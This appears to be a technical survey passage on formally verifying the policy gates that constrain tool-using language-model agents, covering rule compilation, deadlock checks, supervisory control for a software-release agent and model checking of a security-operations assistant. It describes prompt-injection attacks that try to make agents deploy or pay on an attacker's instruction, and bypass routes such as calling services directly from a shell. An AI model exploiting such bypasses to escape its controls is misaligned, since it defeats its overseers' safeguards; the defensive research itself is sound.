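| Overreach onto read-only tools | 5 | 0 |
| Unscoped wildcard | 11 | 2 |
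| All structural defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |
| Rejected for too few votes | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

The rows overlap because a repaired candidate goes on to the vote. The candidates also come from five passes over the same document, so one misreading can count several times.

The checks were still needed with a more capable model. When Yu and colleagues had a frontier model extract the airline rules, 6 of its 91 candidates had an argument mismatch. The model also produced an authentication rule that guarded all 14 airline tools and would have refused every call. The gate caught that rule because it repeats most of the checks whenever it loads a rule file.

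### What ships when the checks are removed

To measure what each check contributes, Yu and colleagues froze a separate pool of 69 airline and 46 retail candidates and recompiled it with different checks switched off. With every check on, the compiler produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function. Without the self-blocking check, the retail rules included the login deadlock. Without the argument check, 3 of 10 airline rules could not function, and without the check for unsatisfiable conditions, 1 of 9 could not. With all the checks off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

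In these last figures, rules that "could not function" include both rules that permanently block a tool and rules whose condition the gate can never evaluate. In some versions of the gate, the second kind never blocks anything, so the figures are not counts of deadlocks. The test for a working rule uses the same three criteria as the self-blocking, argument and satisfiability checks, so a perfect score with all checks on is close to guaranteed. How often the language model made these mistakes is more informative than that score.

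### Replaying the rules on recorded conversations

A rule can pass every static check and still be wrong. The benchmark's telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time there is a reason to send one. The rule passed the static checks because the tool existed and took the right arguments.

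Yu and colleagues catch such errors by replaying the rules over recorded conversations in which an agent completed its task without a gate, and checking which calls the gate would have refused. The inverted rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 calls. The developer should therefore detach the rule from the payment-request tool instead of deleting it.

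The test flags a rule and a tool as a pair if the rule refuses at least 90 percent of the tool's calls. No pair in the airline and retail sets reached that level, and the highest rate was 5 of 6 airline bookings refused. Most refusals in the two sets occurred because the gate requires a new confirmation for each change and the agent had made a second change on a single confirmation.

The replay cannot show what the agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded conversation continues regardless. A rule that refuses one call in ten would pass even if the agent had no other way to proceed in those cases. The replay also covers only situations that occurred in the recordings.

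Some overblocking remained. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them upgrade the cabin. The compiled rule refuses both. In the replayed runs, all 15 of the calls it refused were attempts to change only the cabin, and Yu and colleagues confirmed that the policy permitted at least four of them.

### Violations and completed tasks

To measure violations, Yu and colleagues wrote a separate set of rules by hand and checked every call that changed a record against them. With a 26-billion-parameter agent, the gate reduced the share of these calls that broke a rule from 66.3 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent for the shop. These figures assume that each change needs its own confirmation. If one confirmation may cover several announced changes, the gate reduces the share from 36.8 to 2.6 percent for the airline and from 13.6 to 5.3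 percent for the shop.

The agent's success rate on airline tasks rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent, which could be chance. The share of airline tasks it would complete three times in a row rose from 23 to 37 percent, a statistically significant gain. On retail tasks, the success rate fell from 52.4 to 50.2 percent, which was not significant.

The airline results are weak evidence that the rules leave the agent free to work. When Yu and colleagues repeated the test with a 70-billion-parameter agent, its success rate rose from 22.8 to 46.8 percent, but it made only 28 calls that could change a record in 250 runs. At least 89 of its 117 successful runs therefore changed nothing. The benchmark scores the final state of the records, so the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the records unchanged, as when a customer asks for a cancellation that the policy rules out. An agent with no useful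 action available would do well on such tasks. The retail results are better evidence of progress, because there the smaller agent made nearly as many changes with the gate as without it (582 against 611).

A structurally sound rule set can still prevent much of an agent's useful work. For a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, Yu and colleagues wrote a policy that let the agent message only people and channels the user had named, and open only links the user had given. No attack succeeded, but the agent's success rate when no attack was present fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. Ordinary Slack tasks often require the agent to act on something it has read, such as a link in a colleague's message, and the policy cannot distinguish this from following an attacker's instruction.

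### Two rules that block each other

The self-blocking check examines one rule at a time. Yu and colleagues point out that two rules can each pass it even though each blocks the tool needed to satisfy the other. They built such a pair from their own list of conditions, and the gate loaded it without reporting an error.

The following example is an illustration, as is the check that comes after it, and neither is part of NOMOS. A helpdesk agent has four tools, which search the help pages, verify a customer, open a ticket and issue a refund. Its policy set has two rules:

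- The agent may verify a customer only under an open ticket, so that there is a record of every look at personal data.
- The agent may open a ticket or issue a refund only for a verified customer.

The first rule stops the agent from verifying a customer without a ticket, and the second stops it from opening a ticket without verifying the customer. Each rule passes the self-blocking check because it does not block the tool that would satisfy its own condition. Together, however, they block both tools, so the agent can only search the help pages.

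A simple global check finds this:

1. List the tools that no rule blocks at the start of the run.
2. Add every tool whose blocking conditions the listed tools can clear.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing. Any tool still missing from the list is dead, meaning that the agent can never call it.

For the helpdesk agent, the list starts with the search tool. Searching satisfies neither condition, so the check stops at once and reports the other three tools as dead. If the developer adds an unguarded tool that verifies customers by sending a code to their phone, the list starts with the search and code tools. The next round adds tickets and refunds, and the round after that adds the original verification tool. No tool is dead, but a check that only looked for circles would wrongly report a deadlock, because the two original rules still refer to each other.

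Any tool missing from the list is dead. Suppose instead that the agent called one, and take the first such call in the run. Tools the agent called earlier must have cleared every condition blocking that tool, and those earlier tools were all on the list. Step 2 would then have added the tool, which is a contradiction.

Conversely, the agent can call every listed tool in the order the check added them, provided the calls succeed and each condition stays clear once a tool has cleared it. Rules whose conditions stay clear in this way are *monotone*, because calling a tool can unlock others but never lock them. Under monotone rules, the agent can call every listed tool from any reachable state, not just the starting one. If finishing the task only requires calling certain tools, and all of them are on the list, the system is nonblocking. Each round before the last adds at least one tool, so the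 check is fast even for a large set.

### Running the check without a customer

Some conditions depend on the customer rather than on a tool. The modeller can treat the customer's confirmation as an extra tool that nothing blocks if the run is supervised, and leaves it out if the run is unattended. Other conditions, such as whether a ticket is basic economy, depend on the records. The modeller has to set these at the start and run the check once for each case.

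Yu and colleagues have not released their compiler, but they print every rule that the gate enforced, so anyone can apply the check to those rules. The airline's confirmation rule applies to all six tools that change records, so the agent can't use any of them without a customer to confirm.

In the retail set, the confirmation rule applies to six of the seven tools that change records. The seventh, which changes a customer's address, is the only one an unattended agent could use, and only if the opening message contains enough information for the login. The policy requires confirmation for that change too, but the compiler failed to attach the rule.

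Yu and colleagues met a similar problem in AgentDojo's banking tasks, where the user gives one instruction and answers no questions. Their first banking policy required a separate confirmation, which reduced the number of tasks the agent could complete. They replaced it with a requirement that the user ask for the change in their own messages, so the authorization exists before the run begins. The new condition is weaker because the gate counts any payment to a known payee as requested. In 8 of 288 runs under attack, the agent sent such a payment on an attacker's instruction.

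### Permissions that the agent can use up or lose

The global check is no longer enough when permissions can be used up or revoked. In NOMOS, a confirmation covers one attempt to change a record. Suppose a customer gives one confirmation in advance, and the agent has to cancel one flight and book another. The check lists both tools because the confirmation can unlock either. But the first call uses up the confirmation, so if the agent cancels first, the customer is left without a flight.

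Something similar happened in one of the airline runs. The customer confirmed a booking, but the agent's tool call failed because of a formatting error. When the agent tried again, the gate refused because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent apologised and transferred the customer to a human, which an unattended agent could not have done.

The sequence of actions can matter even when nobody has to confirm them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a gate whose rules can refer to everything that has happened in a run. Under its retail policy, changing the items in an order locks the order, but changing the delivery address does not. An agent that needs to do both must change the address first. The global check lists both tools because the agent can call either one at the start.

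Palumbo and colleagues also publish rules for a coding agent, and these appear to contain a deadlock. The agent may publish its code only after a security scan has passed on every edit. To make the agent scan early, another rule blocks all edits once more than 1,000 lines of changes lack a passing scan. If the scan finds a vulnerability after the agent has exceeded that limit, the agent must edit the code before the scan can pass, but the rule blocks edits until the scan passes. Palumbo and colleagues describe only what happens when the scan succeeds, and the printed rule makes no exception for repairs. The agent could escape only by changing the file in a way that the rule does not count as an edit, perhaps through a shell command.

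The self-blocking check would pass these rules because nothing guards the scanning tool. The global check would pass them too, because the agent can both edit and scan at the start. The global check would also pass the file-cleaning agent's rules, because that agent's disk has room at first.

In these cases, a tool that the check reports as dead is still dead, because taking permissions away never makes a new action possible. But a clean result no longer proves that the agent can finish. A proof has to cover the whole graph of states, in a model whose states include unspent confirmations, locked orders and unscanned lines.

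### What other policy analysers check

FORGE's rules are written in Datalog, a logic language in which each rule derives a new fact from existing ones. Palumbo and colleagues describe several analyses that developers can run on these rules before deployment. One checks for contradictions, where the same facts lead to both "allow" and "deny". Others find rules that are redundant or that a more general rule already covers. Another, called conditional reachability, starts from a verdict and works backwards to list every combination of facts that would produce it.

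"Reachability" here refers to verdicts, not to states of a run. For the helpdesk agent, the analysis would report that the agent may verify a customer if a ticket is open, and may open a ticket if the customer is verified. Both answers are correct, and neither is contradictory. A person who compared them would notice the circle, but the analysis does not check whether any run can meet these conditions. It is also limited on recursive rules, such as one that follows a chain of managers of any length. Comparing such rules is undecidable in general, so the analysis treats recursive conditions as symbols.

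Cedar, an authorization language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), has rules that permit and rules that forbid. Cedar denies a request unless some rule permits it, and a single matching forbid rule overrides every permit. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* (2025) describes a tool that translates these rules into formulas and has a solver examine every possible request. It reports four kinds of problem:

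- a permit rule that adds nothing to another permit rule
- a permit rule whose conditions can never hold
- a permit rule that forbid rules cancel completely
- a type of action for which the policy denies every request

The last of these comes closest to finding a dead tool, but it would miss the login deadlock. A Cedar version of the login rule would allow the lookup tools whenever the request describes the customer as authenticated. The solver would find such a request and report that the policy sometimes allows lookups. A Cedar policy does not describe what actions do, so the solver cannot detect that only a lookup can make the customer authenticated.

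Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, built a compiler that translates agent instructions into Cedar and checks the result for conflicts and vacuous rules. They note that Cedar keeps no record of earlier requests, and leave rules about the order of actions to future work. To test the compiler, they gave it an 88-rule policy for agents that handle medical records and replayed recorded runs through the resulting rules. Across three versions of the agent's tools, the rules blocked 89 of 89, 79 of 84 and 85 of 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record during the benchmark's ordinary tasks.

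Mondl and colleagues present these rates as evidence of thorough coverage, but did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete under the rules. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before a change. A live agent could have tried to comply after a refusal, but an agent in a replay cannot. Still, with nobody there to confirm, the second rule would prevent every change to a record, and checks for conflicts and vacuity would not reveal this.

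A developer can guard against overblocking by stating what a policy must allow. *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this with *floors*, sets of requests that the finished policy must permit. It also uses *ceilings*, which limit what the policy may permit. A solver checks the policy against both and returns a specific request if either check fails. In 200 test cases with a known correct policy, the system produced an equivalent policy in 178, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly.

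A floor that lets the agent look up a customer who has not logged in would expose the faulty login rule immediately, but someone has to think of that request and include it. For the helpdesk agent, a floor that lets it verify a customer without a ticket would contradict the first rule, and one that lets it open a ticket for an unverified customer would contradict the second. The developer would then have to decide which rule to relax.

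## A software release agent: computing a supervisor that keeps completion possible

Policy analysers check existing rules, and when they find a deadlock, the developer still has to decide which rule to change. In supervisory control theory, an engineer instead describes what a system can do, which of its states are harmful and which count as finished. An algorithm then computes a gate that keeps the system out of harmful states and always leaves a path to a finished one, or shows that no such gate exists.

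### Supervisory control theory

Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham set out the theory in 1987 and surveyed it two years later in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*. It applies to systems that change state when separate events occur, such as an operating system or a production line. The engineer supplies four things:

- a model of the *plant*, which is the system as it would behave without a supervisor
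- a division of the plant's events into controllable and uncontrollable ones
- a set of forbidden states
- a set of end states, in which a run counts as finished

For a tool-using agent, the plant includes the language model's proposals, the tools and the people who take part. A supervisor decides in each state which controllable events to permit. It has to permit every uncontrollable event, and it cannot make any event happen. A gate in front of a language model has the same limits. A safety proof doesn't depend on which permitted event occurs next, so it holds even if the model is following an attacker's instructions.

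Many supervisors may be safe and nonblocking for the same plant, and one of them might allow only a single fixed sequence of actions. Engineers therefore usually want the *maximally permissive* supervisor, which permits everything that any other suitable supervisor permits. Which supervisor qualifies depends on what "suitable" means. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* points out that the least restrictive safe supervisor is not the same as the least restrictive nonblocking one.

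### Approvals that an agent can use only once

In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, Gu and Zhu (2026) apply the theory to an agent that releases software. The agent plans a patch, runs tests and a security scan, asks a person to approve the result and then deploys it. A bug report might contain a hidden instruction from an attacker to deploy immediately. The gate blocks any deployment that has not been approved, however the request is worded. It does this by tracking which steps have taken place and what they have used up, not by trying to recognise malicious instructions.

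The gate keeps this record in a Petri net. A Petri net has *places*, which hold marks, and *transitions*, which represent events. A transition can fire only if its input places hold the marks it needs. When it fires, it removes those marks and puts new ones in its output places. The system's state is the number of marks in each place.

Suppose that "approve" adds one mark to a place called *approved*, and "deploy" removes one. Then at any time:

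marks in *approved* = marks at the start + approvals so far − deployments so far

A place cannot hold a negative number of marks, so if it starts empty, the agent can never deploy more often than a person has approved. This follows from the structure of the net, so proving it doesn't require searching the net's states. An "approved" flag would not guarantee this, because the agent could read the same flag twice and deploy twice. If a mark also carries a hash of the approved patch, the agent cannot use the approval to deploy a different patch.

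Budgets work the same way, with one mark for each call the agent may still make. These counting places guarantee safety but not progress, because the agent may exhaust a budget before the run reaches an end state. Something similar happened to the airline agent whose failed call used up the customer's only confirmation.

Gu and Zhu's gate runs a proposed call only if the call passes four checks. The gate's interface must match the call to a transition in the net, a separate validator must accept the call's arguments, the net must hold the marks that the transition needs, and the supervisor must permit it.

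### The synthesis algorithm

The algorithm starts with every state the plant can reach and removes the ones that a supervisor must avoid:

1. Remove the forbidden states.
2. Remove every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. Repeat until there are no more.
3. Remove every state from which no path through the remaining states reaches an end state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until neither removes anything.

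The supervisor then permits a controllable event exactly when it leads to a remaining state.

The following five-state example is much smaller than the system Gu and Zhu analyse. Operators sometimes freeze all releases because of an incident, and no release may go live during a freeze. Once a rollout has started, the deployment service completes it without further instructions.

| State | Events the gate can refuse | Events the gate cannot refuse |
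|---|---|---|
| Review (the start) | none | the reviewer approves (leads to Approved) or rejects (leads to Ended) |
| Approved | the agent starts the rollout (leads to Rolling out) | none |
| Rolling out | none | the rollout finishes normally (leads to Ended) or during a freeze (leads to Harm) |
| Harm (forbidden) | none | none |
| Ended (an end state) | none | none |

The algorithm first removes Harm. It then removes Rolling out, because an uncontrollable event leads from there to Harm. Approved stays for now, since the gate can prevent the rollout from starting. At this point the algorithm has found a safe supervisor, which lets the reviewer approve the release and then blocks its deployment.

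Step 3 removes Approved because its only event leads to a removed state, leaving it no path to an end. Review still has a path to an end, through a rejection. But the gate cannot prevent an approval, which now leads to a removed state, so the algorithm removes Review when it returns to step 2. Only Ended remains. Since the starting state has been removed, no supervisor for this system is both safe and nonblocking. An algorithm that ran each step only once would have missed this, because Review fails step 2 only after Approved is removed.

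The result depends on which events the gate can block. If it could block the reviewer's approval, the supervisor would keep Review, block approvals and permit rejections, so every run could finish, but only by failing.

### What the algorithm proves

Gu and Zhu state in Proposition 1, adapted from Ramadge and Wonham's work, that a safe nonblocking supervisor exists exactly when the algorithm keeps the starting state. In that case, the computed supervisor is safe, nonblocking and maximally permissive. This means that in any state the system can reach under another safe nonblocking supervisor, the computed one permits at least the actions the other permits.

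The proof uses three properties of the set of states that a safe nonblocking supervisor can reach. The set contains no forbidden state, no uncontrollable event leads out of it, and from every state in it, a path within the set leads to an end. The union of any two sets with these properties also has them, so there is a largest such set. The algorithm never removes a member of that largest set, and it stops only when the remaining states have all three properties. The remaining states are therefore the largest set, which contains every state that any safe nonblocking supervisor could reach. The proposition covers supervisors that decide from the current state alone, but Gu and Zhu note that a supervisor that remembers earlier events could not reach states outside this set either.

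If the system has |*Q*| reachable states and the net has |*T*| transitions, the algorithm takes time proportional to at most |*Q*|²|*T*|. Each removal step examines at most |*Q*||*T*| possible firings, and until the algorithm finishes, at least one of any two consecutive steps removes a state. This is fast for a small net, but |*Q*| can grow exponentially with the size of the net. For example, thirty independent yes-or-no facts give over a billion states. The engineer runs the algorithm before deployment, so at run time the gate only looks up the current state in a table.

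The number of states also has to be finite, so Gu and Zhu assume a limit on the number of marks in each place. Ray's undecidability result doesn't apply to their nets because it relies on counters that can grow without limit.

### Five versions of the release agent

The full release net has 20 places and 18 transitions. After planning a patch, the agent runs the tests and the scan in either order. If the patch passes, the agent asks for a review. An approval lets it start one rollout, unless a freeze is in force. An incident can start a freeze at any time, and a *thaw* event ends the freeze. In some versions, the agent can also *abort* an unfinished rollout during a freeze.

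A state is forbidden if a release went live during a freeze. A run ends when a release goes live safely, a check fails, the reviewer rejects the patch, or the agent aborts the rollout. Gu and Zhu ran the algorithm on five versions of this net.

| Version | Reachable states | States left after steps 1 and 2 | States left at the end | States reached under the supervisor | Can a release go live? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
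| Basic: no abort and no thaw | 27 | 26 | 22 | 20 | no |
| With abort | 28 | 27 | 25 | 20 | no |
| With abort and thaw | 30 | 28 | 28 | 28 | yes |
| With abort and thaw, self-completing rollout | 30 | 26 | 24 | 20 | no |
| With abort and thaw, separate publish step | 32 | 30 | 30 | 30 | yes |

In the first three versions, the only uncontrollable events are those that start and end a freeze. The gate can therefore hold back a rollout that has already started.

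In the basic version, a freeze lasts forever. A rollout caught by the freeze must not finish, and nothing else can happen to it. An approval that the agent still holds when the freeze begins is useless, because the agent may start a rollout only when there is no freeze. Both situations are safe, but neither can lead to completion, so the algorithm removes those states. It also removes the corresponding states from before the incident, because an incident may follow any approval. These four removals reduce the number of states from 26 to 22. To stay within the remaining states, the supervisor has to refuse the reviewer's approval. The two states with a live release are still among the 22, but the system can no longer reach them.

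Adding an abort gives a rollout caught by a freeze a way to end. It doesn't help with an unused approval, because there is no rollout to abort, so the supervisor still refuses approvals. Adding a thaw solves the problem because the agent can keep its approval until the freeze ends. The algorithm then removes only the two forbidden states, and releases can go live.

The fourth version assumes that the gate cannot hold back a rollout, because in practice the deployment infrastructure completes a rollout by itself once the agent has started it. If an incident occurs during a rollout and the rollout then completes, the system enters a forbidden state, and the gate can prevent neither event. The algorithm therefore removes every state with a rollout under way, and the supervisor has to stop the agent from starting one. Permitting an abort does not help, because the supervisor cannot ensure that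 the abort happens before the rollout completes. No safe supervisor for this version permits a deployment, even if the engineer gives up the nonblocking requirement.

Gu and Zhu fix this by splitting the rollout into two phases. The infrastructure now completes only a staging phase, which puts the new software in place without making it live. A separate publish call makes it live, and the gate can refuse that call, so a rollout under way no longer leads to harm by itself. The algorithm again removes only the two forbidden states. Apart from calls for which the net lacks the marks, the supervisor refuses only publish calls during a freeze.

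Changing the rules alone would not have achieved this, because the fault was in the deployment mechanism. The order in which states are removed helps an engineer find such a fault. Here, the first states removed after the forbidden ones were those with a rollout under way, which showed that the cause was the rollout's uncontrollable completion.

### When the gate cannot overrule the reviewer

All five versions treat the reviewer's decision and the check results as controllable, although Gu and Zhu acknowledge that these are really outcomes. The supervisors for the basic, abort-only and self-completing rollout versions depend on this assumption. They are nonblocking because they disable every approval and let runs end through a failed check or a rejection. They therefore meet the formal requirement, but the agent can never release anything.

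Gu and Zhu also ran the self-completing version with the checks and the review as uncontrollable events. The elimination then removes states back to and including the starting state, as in the five-state example. The supervisor has to refuse the rollout, so an approval can never be used. It cannot refuse the approval, so it must not let the agent ask for one. A patch that has passed its checks then cannot proceed, and the supervisor cannot refuse the passing result either. Only the six end states remain, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists. The same steps remove the starting state from both versions without a thaw, because an incident can make any approval useless.

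The version with a separate publish step passes this stricter test. It keeps all 30 states whether or not the gate can refuse the reviewer's decision.

### Running the release agent unattended

Even in the version with a separate publish step, reaching an end may depend on people at two points, the reviewer's decision and the thaw.

If no reviewer is present, the modeller must delete the approve and reject transitions and rerun the algorithm. A patch waiting for review can then never reach an end state. If the gate cannot refuse the check results, the algorithm eliminates states all the way back to the start, as before, so no safe nonblocking supervisor exists for the unattended agent. If the gate can refuse them, the supervisor refuses every passing result, and the process can end only with a failed check.

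Approving the release before the run begins would remove the need for a reviewer, since the *approved* place could start with a mark in it. But if the mark has to carry a hash of the patch, nobody can create it until the agent has written the patch.

The thaw matters as much, because deleting it from the version with a separate publish step leaves two kinds of dead end. The agent can never use an approval it holds during a freeze, as in the basic version. A staged release can't be published, and it can't be aborted either, because the net's abort transition applies only to rollouts still under way. The publish step lets the gate keep deployment safe, but completion still depends on the freeze ending. If an engineer has to declare the incident over and nobody is on call, the modeller should treat the thaw as absent.

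Even with a thaw in the model, an agent with a staged release can only wait while the freeze lasts, because the only call available to it in the net is publish, which is forbidden. The file-cleaning agent with a full disk is in the same position.

Gu and Zhu also give conditions under which a nonblocking supervisor reaches an end state with probability one. One condition is that every event the net allows has a positive probability. In their numerical example, the agent makes proposals at an average rate of 1 per unit of time, the reviewer approves at a rate of 0.4 and rejects at 0.1, and a freeze ends at a rate of 0.2. Assuming positive probabilities is another way of assuming fairness. Van Glabbeek and Höfner proved that, under a mild condition on the size of the system, assuming a positive probability for every transition establishes exactly the same liveness properties as assuming strong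 fairness for every transition. If the reviewer is absent, the correct rates for approval and rejection are zero, and the conclusion no longer follows.

A designer could restore the nonblocking guarantee by adding a fallback. Gu and Zhu's general framework allows a run to end when the agent stops without acting or hands the task to a person, but their release net has no transition for either. If the agent could stop at any point before publishing, discarding any staged release and leaving a report, every state would have a path to an end that requires neither a reviewer nor a thaw. The agent still couldn't publish without a reviewer.

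### From the net to the running system

Gu and Zhu prove that safety carries over from the net to the running system under four assumptions, the last of which has two parts. For each assumption, they describe a failure that could occur if it alone did not hold.

| Assumption | What it requires | A failure that it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| A1, initial correspondence | The net's starting state matches the real one | The net starts with an approval that no person gave |
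| A2, step simulation | Each real step changes the system in the way the net records | The interface treats a call that deletes the production database as one that deletes a test copy |
| A3, safety reflection | If the net is not in a forbidden state, the real system is safe | The engineer left credential leaks out of the forbidden states |
| A4(a), no bypass for actions | Every action with consequences passes through the gate | The agent calls the deployment service directly from a shell |
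| A4(b), no bypass for events | The gate receives an authenticated report of every outside event | An incident freezes releases, but the gate receives no report and permits one |

The proof compares the real system with the net step by step. They match at the start (A1). Each real step is an action that the gate admitted, an event that it recorded, or an internal step such as the model's reasoning (A4), and the two still match afterwards (A2). The supervisor never lets the net enter a forbidden state, so the real system is always safe (A3).

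Engineers can enforce A4(a) by sandboxing the agent and keeping the tools' credentials out of its reach. A1 and A3 depend on careful modelling. A2 depends on the gate's software, and Gu and Zhu think errors are most likely in the interface that matches calls to transitions. A4(b) is harder to enforce because no sandbox can make an outside system report an incident. The gate may have to check that system for an active freeze before it permits a release.

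The theorem covers only safety. Even if the net is nonblocking, the four assumptions are not enough to show that the real system makes progress. They require the net to match every step the real system takes, but they do not require the real system to be able to take the steps the net allows. For example, a real system that starts in the right state and then does nothing is safe but never finishes, and it satisfies A2 and A4 because it takes no steps that could violate them.

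This is a general limit of the method. A system *simulates* another if it can match each of the other's steps. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) restates a standard result that simulation preserves formulas in ACTL*, a logic that makes claims only about all runs. Nonblocking (AG EF *done*) also claims that some run exists, and simulation does not preserve such claims. *On the Refinement of Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems* (2008) studies five kinds of simulation that all preserve safety but need extra conditions to preserve liveness.

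The release agent's gate could fail to make progress in several ways that the net does not represent:

- The validator may refuse the arguments of a call that the supervisor permits. Gu and Zhu do not analyse the validator, so their nonblocking proof does not cover a call that it always refuses.
- If an outside event matches nothing that the net expects, the gate stops admitting actions and alerts a person. In an unattended run, nobody responds and the gate stays closed.
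- The deployment service may go down, so that a rollout which the net allows never takes place.

To show that the real system is also nonblocking, an engineer would have to add an assumption in the opposite direction. The assumption is that whenever the net has a path to an end state, the real system can follow such a path, and that path ends at a real end of the task. For an unattended run, the path must not include a person's decision.

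Gu and Zhu's simulation does not test this. They ran a scripted agent 10,000 times at each of several attack rates, where the attacks were injected requests to deploy immediately. The gate prevented every unauthorised deployment, and the agent completed every task. But in the script, all checks passed, the reviewer always approved, every rollout finished and no incident occurred. After a refusal, the script went on to its next step. Gu and Zhu note that a language model might abandon the task, and they analyse the overhead of retries separately.

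### Supervisors that can force events

No supervisor worked for the self-completing rollout because a supervisor could permit an abort but not make it happen. In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) study supervisors that can also force certain events. A forced event happens before any other event can, including uncontrollable ones. A supervisor may be able to force an event that it cannot prevent. In one of their examples, a controller can order a plane to land within the next 15 minutes but cannot put off the landing forever.

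This changes step 2 of the algorithm. A state with an uncontrollable event leading to a removed state can now remain, provided that it also has a forcible event leading to a remaining state. The supervisor then permits only forcible events there. The algorithm must keep a list of these states because a later pass may remove the states their forcible events lead to. If a listed state has no forcible event left that leads to a remaining state, the supervisor cannot pre-empt the uncontrollable event, and the algorithm must remove the listed state too. Reniers and Cai prove that the result is again maximally permissive and nonblocking, and that the worst-case running time grows at the same rate as before.

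The paper applies the method to a small factory with two machines in a line and room for one part between them. Both machines can break down while working. A supervisor that can only refuse events has to stop the first machine from starting in some states, because an uncontrollable event could later lead to a violation. The forcing supervisor lets the machine start and, if needed to prevent a violation, forces the second machine to start or undergo repair.

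If the gate in the release agent's self-completing version can force an abort as soon as an incident occurs, a rollout in progress when the freeze begins ends safely. The algorithm then removes only the two forbidden states, and releases can go live without a separate publish step. The modeller can treat the abort as forcible only if the deployment service guarantees that it takes effect before the rollout completes. The drawback is that the supervisor has to abort every rollout in progress when a freeze begins, however short the freeze, whereas a staged release can wait.

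Forcing is useful in an unattended run because it does not depend on the language model proposing the right call or on a person stepping in. If in every unfinished state the supervisor can force an event that brings the system closer to an end, it can guarantee completion without any fairness assumption. But it cannot force a reviewer to approve a patch or an incident to end, so this guarantee requires a path to an end that avoids such events.

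Reniers and Cai warn that a correct supervisor does not always give a correct implementation, and they identify nonblocking as a source of problems. In standard theory, the plant chooses among the permitted events, but many real controllers make that choice themselves. A controller that always makes the same choice can end up in a livelock.

*MENTOR* (2026) describes a weaker form of forcing for language models. At each point in a task, its software marks which calls are unsafe and which would make progress. If the agent proposes a safe call that makes no progress, the software runs it and suggests a better one. In a stronger mode, the software also blocks the text of unsafe calls as the model writes and makes the text of useful calls more likely. The model still has to produce the call, whereas a forcing supervisor would execute it directly.

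In *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, Tong and Cai (2026) study supervisors that can force events but see only some of the events that occur. Such a supervisor must make the same decision after any two sequences that look the same to it. Tong and Cai give an exact condition, called forcing consistency, for when such a supervisor can enforce a given specification by forcing alone. They also prove that a single maximally permissive supervisor generally does not exist, because two supervisors may each be correct while no correct supervisor permits everything that either one permits.

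For the release agent, the difficulty arises if the gate receives no report of an incident. The gate then can't distinguish a rollout during a freeze from any other rollout, so it must either abort every rollout or risk letting one go live during a freeze.

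## A security operations assistant: checking that a required action eventually happens

A security operations centre watches an organisation's network for intrusions. The motivating example in *CaMeLoT* is an assistant that works there as a junior analyst. The assistant reads alerts, investigates them, and either resolves a case as a false alarm or escalates it. It can also isolate a suspect machine from the network.

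The ticket policy begins "An incident ticket must exist for all steps" and then requires the ticket to be "resolved or escalated to the incident response team before you finish". The approval policy reads "Any isolation of a host requires Incident Response (IR) approval". A host is a machine on the network.

A gate can enforce the approval policy by blocking the assistant from isolating a machine. The ticket policy, like the payment confirmations, imposes a duty, and a gate that only blocks actions cannot make the assistant fulfil it. A developer can instead check in advance whether every possible run closes its tickets.

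### How a model checker tests the requirement

A model checker is a program that takes a finite model of a system and a formula, and determines whether every run of the model satisfies the formula. If some run does not, the checker returns it as a counterexample. In linear temporal logic, the central part of the ticket policy is

G(*open* → F *closed*)

As before, G means "at every point in the run" and F means "at this point or some later one". The label *open* marks states with an unfinished ticket, and *closed* marks states where the assistant has resolved or escalated the ticket. A run that never opens a ticket also satisfies the formula, so *CaMeLoT* has a separate rule requiring the assistant to create a ticket before it requests approval, escalates a case or isolates a machine.

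The standard method has four steps:

1. Negate the formula. A run violates the requirement if F(*open* ∧ G ¬*closed*) holds, meaning that at some point a ticket is open and stays unclosed forever.
2. Build an automaton that accepts exactly the violating runs. Here it needs two states, *watching* and *overdue*, and it reads the run one system state at a time. While watching, it can read anything. When it reads a state with an open ticket, it may move to overdue, where it can continue only while the ticket stays unclosed. It accepts a run if it can be in overdue infinitely often.
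3. Combine the automaton with the system model. Each state of the combined graph pairs a system state with an automaton state, and each step is one that both can take together.
4. Search the combined graph for a reachable loop that contains an overdue pair.

If there is no such loop, every run satisfies the requirement. A violating run would visit overdue pairs infinitely often. Because the graph is finite, it would have to visit one of them twice, and the steps between the two visits would form a loop.

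### A run in which nobody closes the ticket

The following illustrative model does not come from the paper. The assistant asks for approval and asks again whenever a request times out.

| State | Ticket | Possible next steps |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | the assistant opens a ticket (leads to Open) |
| Open | open | the assistant requests approval (leads to Waiting) |
| Waiting | open | the approver approves (leads to Approved), or the request times out (leads to Open) |
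| Approved | open | the assistant isolates the machine and resolves the ticket (leads to Closed) |
| Closed | closed | none, so the run repeats this state |

The checker finds a counterexample that goes from Start to Open and then loops forever between Open and Waiting. The automaton is in its watching state at Start, moves to its overdue state when it reads Open, and stays there.

This loop is a livelock. The gate permits every action in it, and the assistant never isolates a machine without approval. The model is even nonblocking, because an approval would lead from Waiting to Closed. If the assistant instead finished its work and left the ticket open, the loop would be just the final state, repeating forever.

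### Assuming that the approver answers

This check passes if we assume strong fairness, which excludes runs where an action is available infinitely often but never occurs. The looping run is one of these, because the approval is available on every visit to Waiting but never occurs. The checker then ignores this loop, finds no other, and reports that every ticket gets closed, although neither the assistant nor its rules have changed.

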